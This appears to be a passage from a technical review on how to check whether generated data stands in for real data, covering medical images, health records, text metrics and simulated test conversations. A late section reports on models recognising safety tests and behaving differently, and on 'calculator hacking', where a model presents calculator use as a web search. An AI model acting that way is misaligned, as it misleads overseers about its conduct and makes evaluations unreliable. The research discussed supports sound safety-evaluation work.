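A measure from the domain can fail in the same way. One ultrasound collection mixed two kinds of speckle, 95% of one and 5% of the other, and the generator did not reproduce the rarer kind. Kelkar and colleagues compared the real and generated distributions of a signal-to-noise ratio that doctors can use to characterise tissue. This collection had the smallest mismatch of the ultrasound collections, but its FID was one of the higher ones. They suggest that a class with a 5% share may have little effect on the total.

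*Report on the AAPM Grand Challenge on deep generative modeling* (Deshpande, Kelkar and colleagues, 2024) describes a later competition that the American Association of Physicists in Medicine held using the same virtual breast. Twelve entrants trained generators on about 108,000 slices. The organisers dropped entries with an FID above 30 or with images that nearly copied training images, which left nine. They then took more than 3,000 measurements of texture, shape and structure from every image and condensed these into ten features. They compared the distances between pairs of training images with the distances between training and generated images, and ranked the entries by how different the two sets of distances were.

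The FID ranking of the nine entries correlated poorly with the final ranking. FID was still useful as a coarse filter, since the entries it removed were obviously unrealistic. But the organisers' own score also compared distributions, using features chosen for breast images, and the ranking depended heavily on which features they used.

| Overall rank | Rank on texture | Rank on fat-to-gland ratio | Rank on shape | Rank on ligament structure |
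|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 7 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 7 |

The organisers don't claim that their features are sufficient for diagnosis. Someone testing software that reads texture and someone studying breast density would want different generators.

The organisers also looked for faults in individual images. Every entry drew some ligaments wrongly, and even the winner's ligaments had sharp breaks. Three entries produced breasts with a broken outline, in 0.5% to 3% of their images. They could count these faults because every training image passed the same test of shape. This was the competition's closest equivalent to counting impossible dates, and the rates are similar to the date generator's 1.24%.

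Correct proportions did not guarantee variety either. A classifier sorted the second-placed entry's images into the four breast types in exactly the right proportions (10%, 40%, 40% and 10%), but the entry's Coverage for fatty breasts was 0.0, so almost none of the training images of that type had a generated image nearby. The classifier had to assign every image to one of the four types, even those that resembled none of them closely.

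### Blurred tumour edges

In *Metrics that Matter*, Deo, Jia and colleagues (2025) damaged real brain scans in known ways instead of using a simulator. In one experiment they blurred only the edges of tumours, which a surgeon or radiotherapist needs to locate precisely. They report that nearly all of the usual scores, including FID, KID, precision and recall, hardly changed.

They compared the scores with a segmentation test, in which a program trained on real scans outlines the tumour. The outline is usually scored with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area it shares with an expert's outline, divided by the sum of the two areas. If the program marks 100 pixels, the expert marks 80, and 72 pixels are in both outlines, Dice is 144/180 = 0.8.

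Generated scans have no expert outline to compare with, so Deo and colleagues trained a second program to predict Dice from a scan and its outline. They trained it on real scans with deliberately spoiled outlines, for which they could calculate the true Dice. As they blurred the tumour edges more strongly, the predicted Dice fell from 0.948 to 0.932, then 0.893, then 0.845.

The paper's heat map is weaker evidence than it appears that the other scores stayed flat. It standardises the changes across all the scores in each row, so one score with a very large percentage change makes the rest look alike. This happened in the rows for tumours, where one score is at about 4.2 and nearly all the others are at about −0.2. FID probably changed little, since the blur affected a small part of each scan, but the heat map cannot show the size of the change.

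The segmentation test also missed some kinds of damage. The next table covers five kinds, each at its strongest. Before any damage, the predicted Dice was 0.948 for the tumour scans and 0.907 for the others.

| Change to the real scans | Predicted Dice | FID and similar distances |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred tumour edges | 0.845 | hardly changed |
| Noise of the kind MRI scanners produce | 0.451 | got worse |
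| 45% of scans replaced with training scans | 0.909 | improved |
| Rarest arrangement of blood vessels removed | 0.904 | improved |
| Implausible contrast between brain tissues | 0.908 | reacted |

The last row matters most for validity. Deo and colleagues altered the contrast between grey and white matter in a way they describe as physically implausible, and the segmentation program worked as well as before. It had learned to find structures, and its task did not require it to reject implausible scans.

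Deo and colleagues also applied both kinds of check to three generators of brain-vessel scans. The predicted Dice was 0.91 for a diffusion model, 0.86 for a variational autoencoder (which learns to compress and rebuild images) and 0.67 for a GAN. However, the GAN scored better than the autoencoder on several distances. The Dice ranking is probably more relevant to someone who wants to segment vessels, but it relies on one segmentation program and on predicted rather than measured Dice.

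### Extremes in chest X-rays

A set of X-rays can contain only possible images and still lack the unusual ones, which often show disease. Tam and Engelhardt (2025), in *Assessing the Distributional Fidelity of Synthetic Chest X-Rays*, looked for this fault with features that doctors use. They measured the heart and lungs in each image with a segmentation network, then calculated the left–right lung ratio and the cardiothoracic ratio, which is the width of the heart divided by the width of the chest and is high when the heart is enlarged.

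They proposed a new distance, the embedded characteristic score (ECS):

ECS = (1/(pT)) Σ | average of exp(iTf(x)) over real images − average of exp(iTf(x)) over generated images |

The sum runs over the p features f, T is a small positive number chosen by the evaluator, and exp(iTf(x)) is the complex number cos(Tf(x)) + i sin(Tf(x)). Its average depends on more than the feature's mean and variance. For the earlier example of a normally distributed real feature and a generator that produces only +1 and −1, the averages at T = 1 are 0.607 and 0.540, so the score is 0.066, while the Fréchet distance is 0. In Tam and Engelhardt's simulations, the ECS also rose as they gave one distribution heavier tails, while the Fréchet distance stayed at exactly 0.

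They then compared real chest X-rays with images from a GAN trained on the same collection. The ECS between the real and generated images was about five times as large as it typically is between two sets of real X-rays, while the Fréchet distance on the same features was about 2.2 times as large.

The score seems to reflect mostly a shift in the averages, so it is weaker evidence about extremes than this comparison suggests. When T is small, exp(iTf) is close to 1 + iTf, so the ECS is close to the average difference between the feature means. A difference in the tails would make the score change with T, but it was 0.021 at T = 1, 0.5 and 0.1. The histograms are better evidence about the extremes. The generated lung ratios matched the centre of the real distribution but had much less spread, and the generated heart ratios matched neither the centre nor the extremes.

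### Medical or everyday encoders?

*Feature Extraction for Generative Medical Imaging Evaluation* (2023) gives evidence that an encoder trained on medical images is not automatically the better choice for comparing medical images. The study computed Fréchet distances with seven encoders trained on ImageNet's everyday photographs, and with others trained on RadImageNet, a large collection of radiology images. On chest X-rays, the ImageNet encoders ranked four versions of a generator in the same order as radiologists did. The RadImageNet encoders gave unstable rankings that contradicted the radiologists'.

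Four versions can be ranked in only 24 orders, so one encoder would match the radiologists by chance about 4% of the time. The seven ImageNet encoders also correlated strongly with one another, so they are not seven independent confirmations. On another collection, both the ImageNet encoders' rankings and the human rankings were inconsistent.

*M3-Score* reports the opposite result for a newer encoder trained on the same radiology collection, which separated real from generated brain scans with an AUROC of 0.82, against 0.56 for Inception. (The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen generated scan gets a higher "generated" score than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5.) The two findings are compatible because the newer encoder is a different kind of network and was tested on telling real scans from generated ones, not on ranking generators as radiologists would. An encoder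 could be very good at detecting faint traces of generation that no radiologist would care about.

Encoders can be tested against the images' usefulness for a task as well as against radiologists' judgments of realism. *A Pragmatic Note on Evaluating Generative Models with Fréchet Inception Distance* (2025) points out that the comparison with radiologists did not test usefulness, and it sets out to do so for an encoder trained on retinal photographs. Until more such tests exist, an evaluator has little reason to assume that either kind of encoder is better for a new type of scan.

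### What dermatologists can and cannot confirm

Specialists' judgments of generated medical images often don't match automatic scores. *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (Kumarasinghe, Bui and Ghanbarzadeh, 2026) summarises a study in which Luschi and colleagues showed synthetic melanomas to 17 dermatologists and, for 25 of the images, compared the dermatologists' diagnostic accuracy with LPIPS, an automatic measure of how different two images look. The correlations ranged from −0.24 to −0.36, and none was statistically significant. But with 25 images, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.4 to be significant at the 5% level, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

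The dermatologists in that study distinguished real from synthetic images 64% of the time. Three other dermatologists did worse in *Modifying the severity and appearance of psoriasis using deep learning*, correctly identifying 60% of the real photographs and 50% of the generated ones. That test used only 50 images, 13 of them real.

Results like these support the claim that the images look real, which is weaker than the claim that they are valid. A generated image of melanoma has no patient to biopsy, so a dermatologist can judge only whether it looks like melanoma. According to *When expertise fails*, a study of generated vitiligo images, the field still lacks agreed clinical tests for whether synthetic images are biologically valid rather than just visually plausible.

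Expert opinion can still be valuable as a filter. Kumarasinghe and colleagues describe a study in which Nagi and colleagues had paediatric dermatologists approve or reject synthetic images one by one. A classifier that used only the approved images did better than one trained on real data alone and one that used the whole unfiltered set. Kumarasinghe and colleagues also cite a study by Wang and colleagues in which generated images of skin disease were often medically inaccurate and made diagnosis worse. After the researchers corrected the images using expert feedback, accuracy rose by 9 to 14 percentage points. Both groups used experts as a fallible validity check, in the sense of the previous section.

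### Training on synthetic data and testing on real data

The most common domain test checks whether generated data can be used to train a model for a particular task, such as predicting which patients will die in hospital. An evaluator trains one model only on generated data and another on real data, then tests both on the same real cases, which neither the generator nor the models have seen. This method is called "train on synthetic, test on real", and the gap between the two models' results shows how much performance is lost by training on generated data.

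Whether invalid instances harm a program trained on them depends on the task. Suppose a program trains on dates from the date generator and learns to predict, from the month and day, whether a date falls in the first half of the year. The month alone determines the answer, so the program gets every real date right, although 1.24% of its training dates don't exist.

Now suppose the program trained on generated dates sees only the day number and must predict whether the month has 31 days. For a real 31st the answer is always yes. In the generator's output, only 59.5% of 31sts fall in such months, the same as for every other day number, so the program learns nothing from the day. It is still as accurate on real dates as a program trained on real dates, because both do best by always answering yes, which is right 59.5% of the time. Its AUROC is slightly lower, at 0.50 against 0.52 for the program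 trained on real dates.

A small gap is therefore good evidence that the generated data contain what this model needs for this task, but weak evidence about individual instances, other tasks or other models. A generator that copied its training data would have no gap. A large gap does not show that the instances are invalid, since a generator that produced only the valid date 1 January would also have a large gap.

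Kumarasinghe and colleagues used a version of this test to evaluate the scores. They trained a diffusion model on 8,012 photographs and generated 275,472 images of skin lesions with it. They then used each of 16 scores to select a training set from these images, and trained a classifier on each set. They tested the classifiers on real photographs, using a measure that penalises missed cases more than false alarms, and compared them with a classifier trained on images picked at random.

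No score was best for every type of lesion. Selecting by FID gave the best classifier for vascular lesions, but was no better than random selection for dermatofibroma, a benign growth. Dermatofibroma was the rarest type, with 92 training photographs, so it was one of the types that most needed synthetic images.

The researchers then weighted the scores separately for each type of lesion, according to how much each score had helped. Adding the images selected this way to real training data improved the average result by 0.014 to 0.016 over selection by FID, and by about 0.03 over random selection. Selection by FID was therefore useful on average, with roughly half the benefit of the tailored method. The advantage disappeared with another classifier, ResNet-50, which is a reason to treat such results as specific to a particular pairing of data and model. The generator setting with the best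 FID also produced the images closest to the training photographs, so its score may partly reflect closeness to particular patients' images.

### Health records that match nobody

In *Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data*, Pilgram, El Kababji and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger task test on patient records. They treated each of 12 real collections, mostly of several hundred thousand to several million people, as a complete population. By choosing different sets of columns, they made 6,354 versions of these populations. For each version, they trained seven generators on 10,000 records and produced ten synthetic sets from each generator.

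A synthetic record counted as a hallucination if no record in the whole population matched it exactly. The hallucination rate ranged from 0.3% to 100%, with a median of 99.1%, and it rose as the records became more complex.

The median hallucination rate of 99.1% does not mean that most of the records were invalid. The rate counts every generated record that matches nobody in the population, including plausible ones as well as impossible ones. For example, take a population of a million people, each described by 30 independent yes-or-no answers, with both answers equally likely. There are about 1.07 billion possible records, so even a perfect generator would have a hallucination rate of 99.9%, as would a new group of real people.

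Pilgram and colleagues then tested whether hallucinations harmed prediction. They predicted a yes-or-no outcome for each population with two kinds of model, boosted decision trees and a neural network. For most generators, the hallucination rate had no detectable effect. The largest significant effect was a fall in AUROC of 0.0002 for each percentage point of hallucinations, or 0.02 if the rate rose from 0% to 100%.

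This result is less surprising because the researchers made records more complex by adding columns that the prediction task did not need. A record could easily match nobody because of an odd combination in those columns, even if the columns that mattered for the prediction were fine. Only about 20% of the trained generators came from populations where the rate varied enough for the analysis, so we can conclude little from this finding about the most complex records, nearly all of which were hallucinations.

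A small effect of hallucinations also doesn't mean the synthetic data were as good as real data. The table gives median AUROCs on real held-out patients for five of the populations.

| Population | Trees, trained on real data | Trees, trained on synthetic data | Network, trained on real data | Network, trained on synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Births in Ontario | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
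| Canadian health survey | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Florida hospital discharges | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| California hospital discharges | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Canadian COVID-19 cases | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.74 |

Pilgram and colleagues describe the loss as low across all the populations. That is fair for the births and for most of the neural networks, but hard to accept for COVID-19 or for the decision trees on hospital discharges, where the advantage over guessing fell by about half. The same synthetic records could be nearly as useful as real ones for one model and much less useful for another.

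Averages over all patients can also hide harm to a small group. If a group makes up 1% of 10,000 test patients, a model could go from getting all of them right to getting all of them wrong and lose only one percentage point of overall accuracy. Koul, Duran and Hernandez-Boussard (2025), in the opinion article *Synthetic data, synthetic trust*, warn against expanding the records of ten Native American patients into a thousand synthetic ones, because the larger number gives an impression of variety that ten patients cannot provide. They suggest checking under-represented groups separately and, for example, allowing sensitivity (the share of true cases that a model finds) to fall by at most 5%.

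### Where scores and domain tests agreed

Better scores sometimes go with better performance in the domain. In *Efficacy of Image Similarity as a Metric*, Wallace, Heng and colleagues (2025) studied a program that had learned from 650 real scans to outline fluid in the retina. They trained several GANs with different settings and added each one's output to the real training data. To reduce the influence of luck, they trained the program at least 30 times for each comparison, and they tested it on 95 scans kept out of all training.

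Generated scans with a high FID hardly improved the outlines. As FID fell, the improvement grew and held up better with more images. FID worked well here, especially given how few real scans there were.

The relationship between FID and usefulness was different for ordinary variations of the real scans, such as blurred or mirrored copies. Very slightly blurred copies had an FID of 0.4 and mirrored ones 13.6, while one set of generated scans had 71.9, but generated scans were generally more useful than the altered copies. Wallace and colleagues suggest that added images help only if they differ enough from those already in the training set. An FID near zero could therefore be a bad sign. FID indicated usefulness only among images made in the same way.

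Killeen, Wan and colleagues (2025) report another favourable case in *Towards Virtual Clinical Trials of Radiology AI with Conditional Generative Modeling*. Their model generates full-body CT scans for patients of a given sex, age, height and weight. Its FID was 5.97, similar to earlier work. The researchers then measured the anatomy with a separate program. Organ volumes in the generated scans had an average correlation of 0.91 with those in real scans, and organ positions had a correlation of 0.96. Average height, weight and bone density were also close to those of real patients in the same categories.

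These are stronger checks than FID, although a correlation could still be perfect if every organ were 20% too large. When the researchers inspected 100 scans by eye, 98 had the anatomy of the requested sex. Two failures in 100 are compatible with a true failure rate between about 0.2% and 7%. The study covers only one generator, so it shows that a good FID and sound anatomy can occur together, but not that the generator with the best FID would also have the best anatomy.

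Users also cannot request some kinds of real patients from the generator. One training scan shows a 66-year-old man whose right leg has been amputated. When Killeen and colleagues requested a man of similar age, height and weight, the generated patient had both legs, because they could not specify missing limbs. The generated scan shows a possible patient, but it would be wrong for testing software on patients with an amputated leg.

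## Do the same checks work for generated text and simulated test conversations?

A generated scan with one organ slightly out of place is still nearly right, so a distance that places it close to real scans is only slightly misleading. Distances can mislead more for text. "The clinic is open on 14 March" and "The clinic is closed on 14 March" differ by one word, but only one can be true. Text encoders are usually language models, and their features mostly reflect topic, vocabulary and style. The two sentences share nearly all of that, so the encoder tends to place the false one very close to the true one.

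*The Semantic Illusion* (2025) describes this problem in systems that answer questions from source documents. It reports that 87% of the false answers in HaluEval, a collection written by ChatGPT, were subtle rewordings or inferences that seemed to follow from the source. Detection by similarity also flagged every correct answer as false. However, *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) found that a simple similarity score separated true from false answers in HaluEval's question-answering part with an AUROC of 0.941.

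The two results can both hold, because similarity to the source can be a good guide on average and still miss the most plausible false answers. Suppose 6% of the false answers are closer to the source than any correct answer, and the other 94% are farther away than any correct answer. The AUROC is then 0.94, but a detector must flag every correct answer to catch 95% of the false ones.

### MAUVE

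Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, carried the idea of a precision-recall curve over to text. Their score takes four steps.

1. Encode each human and each generated text as one list of numbers.
2. Cluster the pooled sets, as the 2018 precision-recall method does for images, to get each cluster's share of the human texts (P) and of the generated texts (Q).
3. For each λ between 0 and 1, form the mixture R = λP + (1 − λ)Q. Compute KL(Q‖R) = Σ Q log(Q/R), which is large when the generator often writes things that people rarely write, and KL(P‖R), which is large when it neglects things that people do write.
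4. Plot exp(−c·KL(Q‖R)) against exp(−c·KL(P‖R)) for every λ, where c is a scaling constant, and take the area under the curve.

The score is 1 if the two sets of shares are identical and approaches 0 as they diverge. The mixture is necessary because KL(P‖Q) would be infinite if any cluster contained human text but no generated text.

For example, suppose human texts split evenly between two clusters and the generator writes only texts from the first cluster. The MAUVE score is 0.89 with c = 1 and 0.28 with c = 5. A MAUVE score is therefore hard to interpret unless it is compared with others computed under the same settings.

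Comparing real text with other real text gives a baseline for judging generated text, but the baseline varies widely. *GEMCo* (2026) describes a substitute for confidential counselling conversations. Two random halves of the real conversations scored 0.94 against each other, and the substitute scored 0.56 against the real data. But when the researchers compared the shorter half of the real messages with the longer half, the score was only 0.06. In *Accounting for Irregular State Transitions through Belief Estimation in Online Medical Consultation* (2026), real online consultations from other collections averaged 0.523 against the reference collection, while simulated ones averaged 0.274. A simulator that scores 0.5 could therefore be as close to the reference as real data from another website, or much farther from it than new data from the same website.

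Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026), in *SOL*, found that the MAUVE score had not stabilized even with 5,000 texts, and that it barely changed when they replaced words near the beginning of each text. MAUVE usually uses features from the language model's state after the last word. SOL instead keeps the features at every word, so each text becomes a cloud of points, and compares the two collections of clouds with a sliced Wasserstein distance.

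They also tested a common alternative, generative perplexity, which measures how improbable the generated texts are under a fixed language model. As they replaced a set of real web texts with copies of a single one, perplexity fell from 14.1 to 8.9, a better score, while SOL rose sharply, as it should.

The evidence that SOL agrees with people better than MAUVE does is weaker. When both used the same encoder to score how human-like eight systems' texts seemed, the rank correlation with human judgement was 0.881 for SOL and 0.857 for MAUVE. Swapping two neighbours in an otherwise perfect ranking of eight systems would lower the correlation by the same 0.024. A newer encoder raised SOL's correlation to 0.952, so the choice of encoder again mattered more than the choice of distance.

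### Fidelity and diversity for text

*Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs* (2024) applied precision and recall to language models, using the same nearest-neighbour balls as for images. Models had higher precision and lower recall after they were trained to follow instructions. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) found that raising the temperature, which makes a model choose more unlikely words, often lowers recall. The extra variety apparently consists of texts that people would not write.

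Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, replace the balls with optimal transport. They use three quantities:

- N, the average distance from a generated text to the nearest reference text
- W, the average distance in the cheapest matching that uses every reference text equally
- κ, the average distance between two reference texts drawn at random

The two scores are

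fidelity = exp(−N/κ) and diversity = exp(−(W − N)/κ)

N equals Chamfer-Fidelity with one neighbour. W is never smaller than N, because the matching must also cover the reference texts that the generator missed, and diversity measures that extra distance. In the earlier one-number example, the real samples are at 0, 1, 2, 6, 7 and 8 and the generated ones are at 0.4, 0.9, 1.3, 1.7, 2.6 and 4. N is 0.62, W is 2.32 and κ is 3.44, so fidelity is 0.84 and diversity is 0.61. Diversity is lower because the generated samples miss the group around 7.

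Their main experiment used GSM8K, a set of school math problems. For each dataset, they took between 0.1% and 10% of the training problems as seeds and had GPT-4.1 write variations on them until the dataset was about as large as the original. Datasets built from more seeds were more varied. The reference set was also synthetic, containing one variation on each original problem, so that differences in writing style would not distort the comparison. They then trained a small language model on each of the seven datasets and tested it on real GSM8K problems.

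Diversity correlated almost perfectly with test accuracy (r = 0.973), while fidelity did not correlate significantly (r = −0.67, p = 0.099). This is encouraging for checking data before training. But the researchers deliberately varied only the number of seeds across the seven datasets, and both accuracy and diversity rose with it. The results therefore don't show whether diversity would predict accuracy for datasets that differ in other ways, such as how many of their solutions are wrong. A wrong number in a solution would probably change either score very little, although checking the arithmetic with a calculator would catch it.

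### Simulated users

Developers also generate whole conversations, often with a language model playing the user. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compares 24 such simulators with real users from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. For each task, the researchers took 5,000 real conversations and had every simulator pursue the same goals. Another language model described how each user behaved, including how they made requests and gave feedback. The researchers then encoded these descriptions, grouped them into 500 clusters and compared the shares of real and simulated users in each cluster.

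On coding tasks, the divergence was 0.028 between two groups of real users and 0.246 between real users and the best simulator. The gap was larger on writing tasks for every simulator. When the researchers encoded the raw conversations instead of the descriptions, all the simulators looked close to real users, because simulators and users discussed the same topics in similar words.

Zhou and colleagues found that simulated customers made an agent look more successful than real ones did. Simulated users also gave uniformly more positive feedback, and more capable models were not necessarily more faithful simulators. *SimulatorArena* (2025), however, concludes that simulated users can be an effective, cheap substitute for real ones when comparing assistants over several turns. Both could be right, since a simulator that rates every assistant too highly may still rank them correctly.

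### Test conversations that should resemble real use

Before releasing a model, developers often test it in invented situations to learn how it will behave with real users, so the target domain is real use of the model. Petri, an open-source tool from the AI company Anthropic, uses one language model as an "auditor" that plays the user and makes up the results when the tested model searches files or runs commands.

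An invented conversation can be unrealistic because of its task or its environment. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, separated the two. The researchers collected logs of the institute's own staff using the coding assistant Claude Code, summarised the tasks, and had an improved version of Petri re-create them, so only the environment could reveal which transcript was real. When models had to pick the test transcript from a pair, the best was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance. Models could still recognise the institute's invented high-stakes scenarios, because a convincing environment cannot hide that people rarely give models such tasks in practice.

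*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) turns such comparisons into a score called the realism win rate. A language model compares a test transcript with each of 25 or 30 real ones and picks the one it judges to be the test. The score is the share of pairs in which it picks the real transcript, so 8 wrong picks out of 25 give a score of 32%.

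Two later studies used the same score. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had the auditor draft several versions of each message and keep the most realistic one. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut real coding sessions partway through and let the auditor continue them for up to three exchanges.

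| Study | How the conversations were made | Realism win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kissane and colleagues | auditor invents everything | 4.6% |
| | auditor gets real instructions, tools and code | 32.8% |
| Ahlqvist and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | auditor invents everything | 10% |
| | auditor revises and selects each message | 26% |
| Lim and Neo | auditor invents everything | 29% |
| | auditor continues a real session | 42% |
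| | the real sessions themselves | 43% |

The improvement is clear within each study, but the same basic method scores from 4.6% to 29% across studies because their scenarios, judges and real transcripts differ.

Continuing real sessions appears to be the best method, with results almost as convincing as the sessions themselves. But the judge read the real opening together with the generated ending, so the score does not measure how realistic the ending is alone. The comparison also used only ten sessions.

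A test conversation can seem unrealistic even when its individual messages are realistic. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* reports that a tool for writing realistic user messages failed to make long test conversations more realistic. They were still recognizable as artificial because of the story they followed and the harmful nature of the scenario.

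### Why a language model's realism score is weak evidence

A judge can mistake real conversations for tests. When Kissane and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rate transcripts from 0 to 10 for realism, it confidently labelled some real coding sessions as tests, and its ratings clustered at a few values. The win rate varies more smoothly but has a similar bias. When they compared real transcripts with one another, the same judge tended to pick those involving harmful requests as the tests. A low score may therefore reflect an unusual subject rather than how well the developer imitated reality.

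A high score may only mean that the judge is weak, a problem that poorly trained classifiers share. In one experiment by Ahlqvist and colleagues, each tested model also judged the realism of its own tests. Before any improvement, the win rate was 66% with Claude Haiku 4.5, 12% with Sonnet 4.6 and 3% with Opus 4.7.

Ahlqvist and colleagues' method also optimises the score fairly directly. One copy of the tested model chose the most realistic message at each step, and another judged the finished transcript. This resembles training an image generator on the encoder that later evaluates it, so part of the gain may come from removing the cues this particular model relies on. The revised conversations also drifted away from the situation they were meant to test. For GPT-5.5, a score for following the test's instructions fell from 0.88 to 0.73. Ahlqvist and colleagues acknowledge that they did not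 validate the judges used for the win rate and the instruction score against human ratings.

### When the tested model recognises the test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would with real users. Anthropic warns that this can make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a model gives harmful advice in 1% of real conversations, but recognises 80% of tests and never gives harmful advice in those. The measured rate will be about 0.2%, and running more tests will not correct the error.

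A model can recognise a test from small faults in the simulated environment. In one of Lim and Neo's conversations, the tested model remarked that an invented file identifier looked fake. A log entry dated 31 April could have the same effect. Counting such remarks gives a minimum estimate of how often a model recognises tests, because it can do so without mentioning it. Asking the model directly whether a transcript is a test gives an estimate closer to a maximum.

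A test result can be right even if the model recognised the test. When Kissane and colleagues made their coding tests more realistic, Sonnet 4.5's rate of cheating did not change significantly. With more realistic tests, Ahlqvist and colleagues found more concerning behaviour in three models and less in a fourth. A developer who knows only that a model recognised the test can't tell how far off the result is, or whether it is too high or too low.

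### Checking forecasts against real use

Developers can avoid judging realism by eye if they predict how often something will happen after release and then count how often it does. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They removed the last reply from real conversations with an older model and had the new model write a replacement. The same automatic graders counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new replies and later in real use.

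GPT-5.2 classified only 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and at least 98.9% of traditional test sets. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so the forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might have been 15 or 6.7.

The forecasts were best at predicting large changes. In 13 cases, a type of forbidden content became at least 1.5 times more or less common. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation was no more accurate on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, and it was closer to the real rate for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour.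 It was closer for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, but a developer does not know in advance which those will be.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments. Williams and colleagues estimate that simulating the environment perfectly would have reduced the largest error to a factor of about 2.5.

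Tools are especially hard to simulate because their results depend on files and websites that change. In a separate test on coding sessions by OpenAI employees, a language model imitated the tools' responses. A judge mistook replies produced with these imitations for real ones in 11.6% of comparisons. When the model had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool results and read-only network services, the rate rose to 49.5%, where 50% would mean the judge was guessing.

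This is much stronger evidence than a realism score, because the forecast could have failed and in one case clearly did. The evidence still depends on the graders, because the forecast will look accurate if they miss the same misbehaviour before and after release. Outside researchers also don't have access to the private conversations. When Williams and colleagues used older public conversations from WildChat instead, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

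The method provides little information about rare events. OpenAI puts the method's limit at about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

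## When can generated samples stand in for observations?

A hospital that has measured the blood pressure of 100 patients can fit a generator to the readings and draw 10,000 more. The generated readings may pass every check described so far, but the hospital has still measured only 100 patients. Whether the larger set is more informative depends on what went into the generator besides those measurements.

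### Why more draws add no information

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, express the limit in terms of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let X be the process in the world, D the data collected from it, and Z the fitted model. If the model learns about X only through D, then

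I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D)

By the data processing inequality, no computation on the data can provide more information about the source than the data already contain. Sampling from the model is another such computation, so the limit applies to generated samples too. The random numbers used in sampling don't help, because they are independent of X.

For example, suppose a coin is either fair or two-headed, and one toss lands heads. A generator fitted to that toss outputs heads a thousand times. A thousand real tosses that all landed heads would make it almost certain that the coin is two-headed, but the generated ones add no evidence beyond the original toss, because the generator would have produced the same output if a fair coin had landed heads once.

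*Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge* (Dale, Rodu and Baiocchi, 2026) proves a version of this for statistical estimates. It uses Fisher information, which measures how precisely data can determine an unknown quantity θ, such as the average blood pressure of all patients. An unbiased estimate has a variance of at least 1 divided by the Fisher information. For n independent values from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the information about the mean is n/σ², so the variance is at least σ²/n.

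The proof is short. Let X now be the real sample, and let S be a synthetic sample from a generator that depends only on X. The probability of obtaining both is

p_θ(X) × q(S given X)

Once X is known, the generator is fixed, so the second factor does not contain θ. Fisher information depends on how the logarithm of this product changes with θ. That logarithm is a sum, and the term from S does not change with θ. The real and synthetic samples together therefore contain exactly as much information about θ as the real sample alone. Dale and colleagues compare this to the bootstrap, in which statisticians draw repeatedly from their own data to estimate uncertainty. Even a million such draws would not make the original average more precise.

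Someone who receives only the synthetic sample has at most the information in the real one. If the hospital publishes 10,000 synthetic readings from a normal distribution fitted to its 100 real ones, their average has a variance of σ²/100 + σ²/10,000, about the same as the average of 99 real readings. Dale and colleagues therefore stress that users need to know how large the original sample was. Users also need to know whether it overlaps with real data they already have.

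### The pooling error

The mistake is clearest when an analyst adds synthetic values to real ones and treats them all as real. Suppose the analyst has n real values with mean x̄ and standard deviation s, and draws n more from a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation.

1. The usual formula for 2n independent values gives the pooled mean a variance of s²/2n.
2. The mean of the synthetic values is actually x̄ plus a random error with variance s²/n. The pooled mean lies halfway between the two means, so it equals x̄ plus half of that error.
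3. The variance of x̄ itself is about s²/n, and half the error adds a quarter of s²/n. The true variance is 1.25 s²/n.

The true variance is 2.5 times the claimed one. A nominal 95% interval extends 1.96 claimed standard errors to each side, which is only 1.24 true standard errors, so it contains the true mean about 78% of the time. The pooled estimate is also worse than an estimate from the real data alone, because the synthetic values add noise.

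Adding more synthetic values removes the extra noise but makes the interval much more misleading. The variances below are in units of s²/n, for large n.

| Synthetic values per real value | Claimed variance | True variance | Coverage of the "95%" interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 95% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 78% |
| 9 | 0.10 | 1.09 | 45% |
| 99 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 15% |

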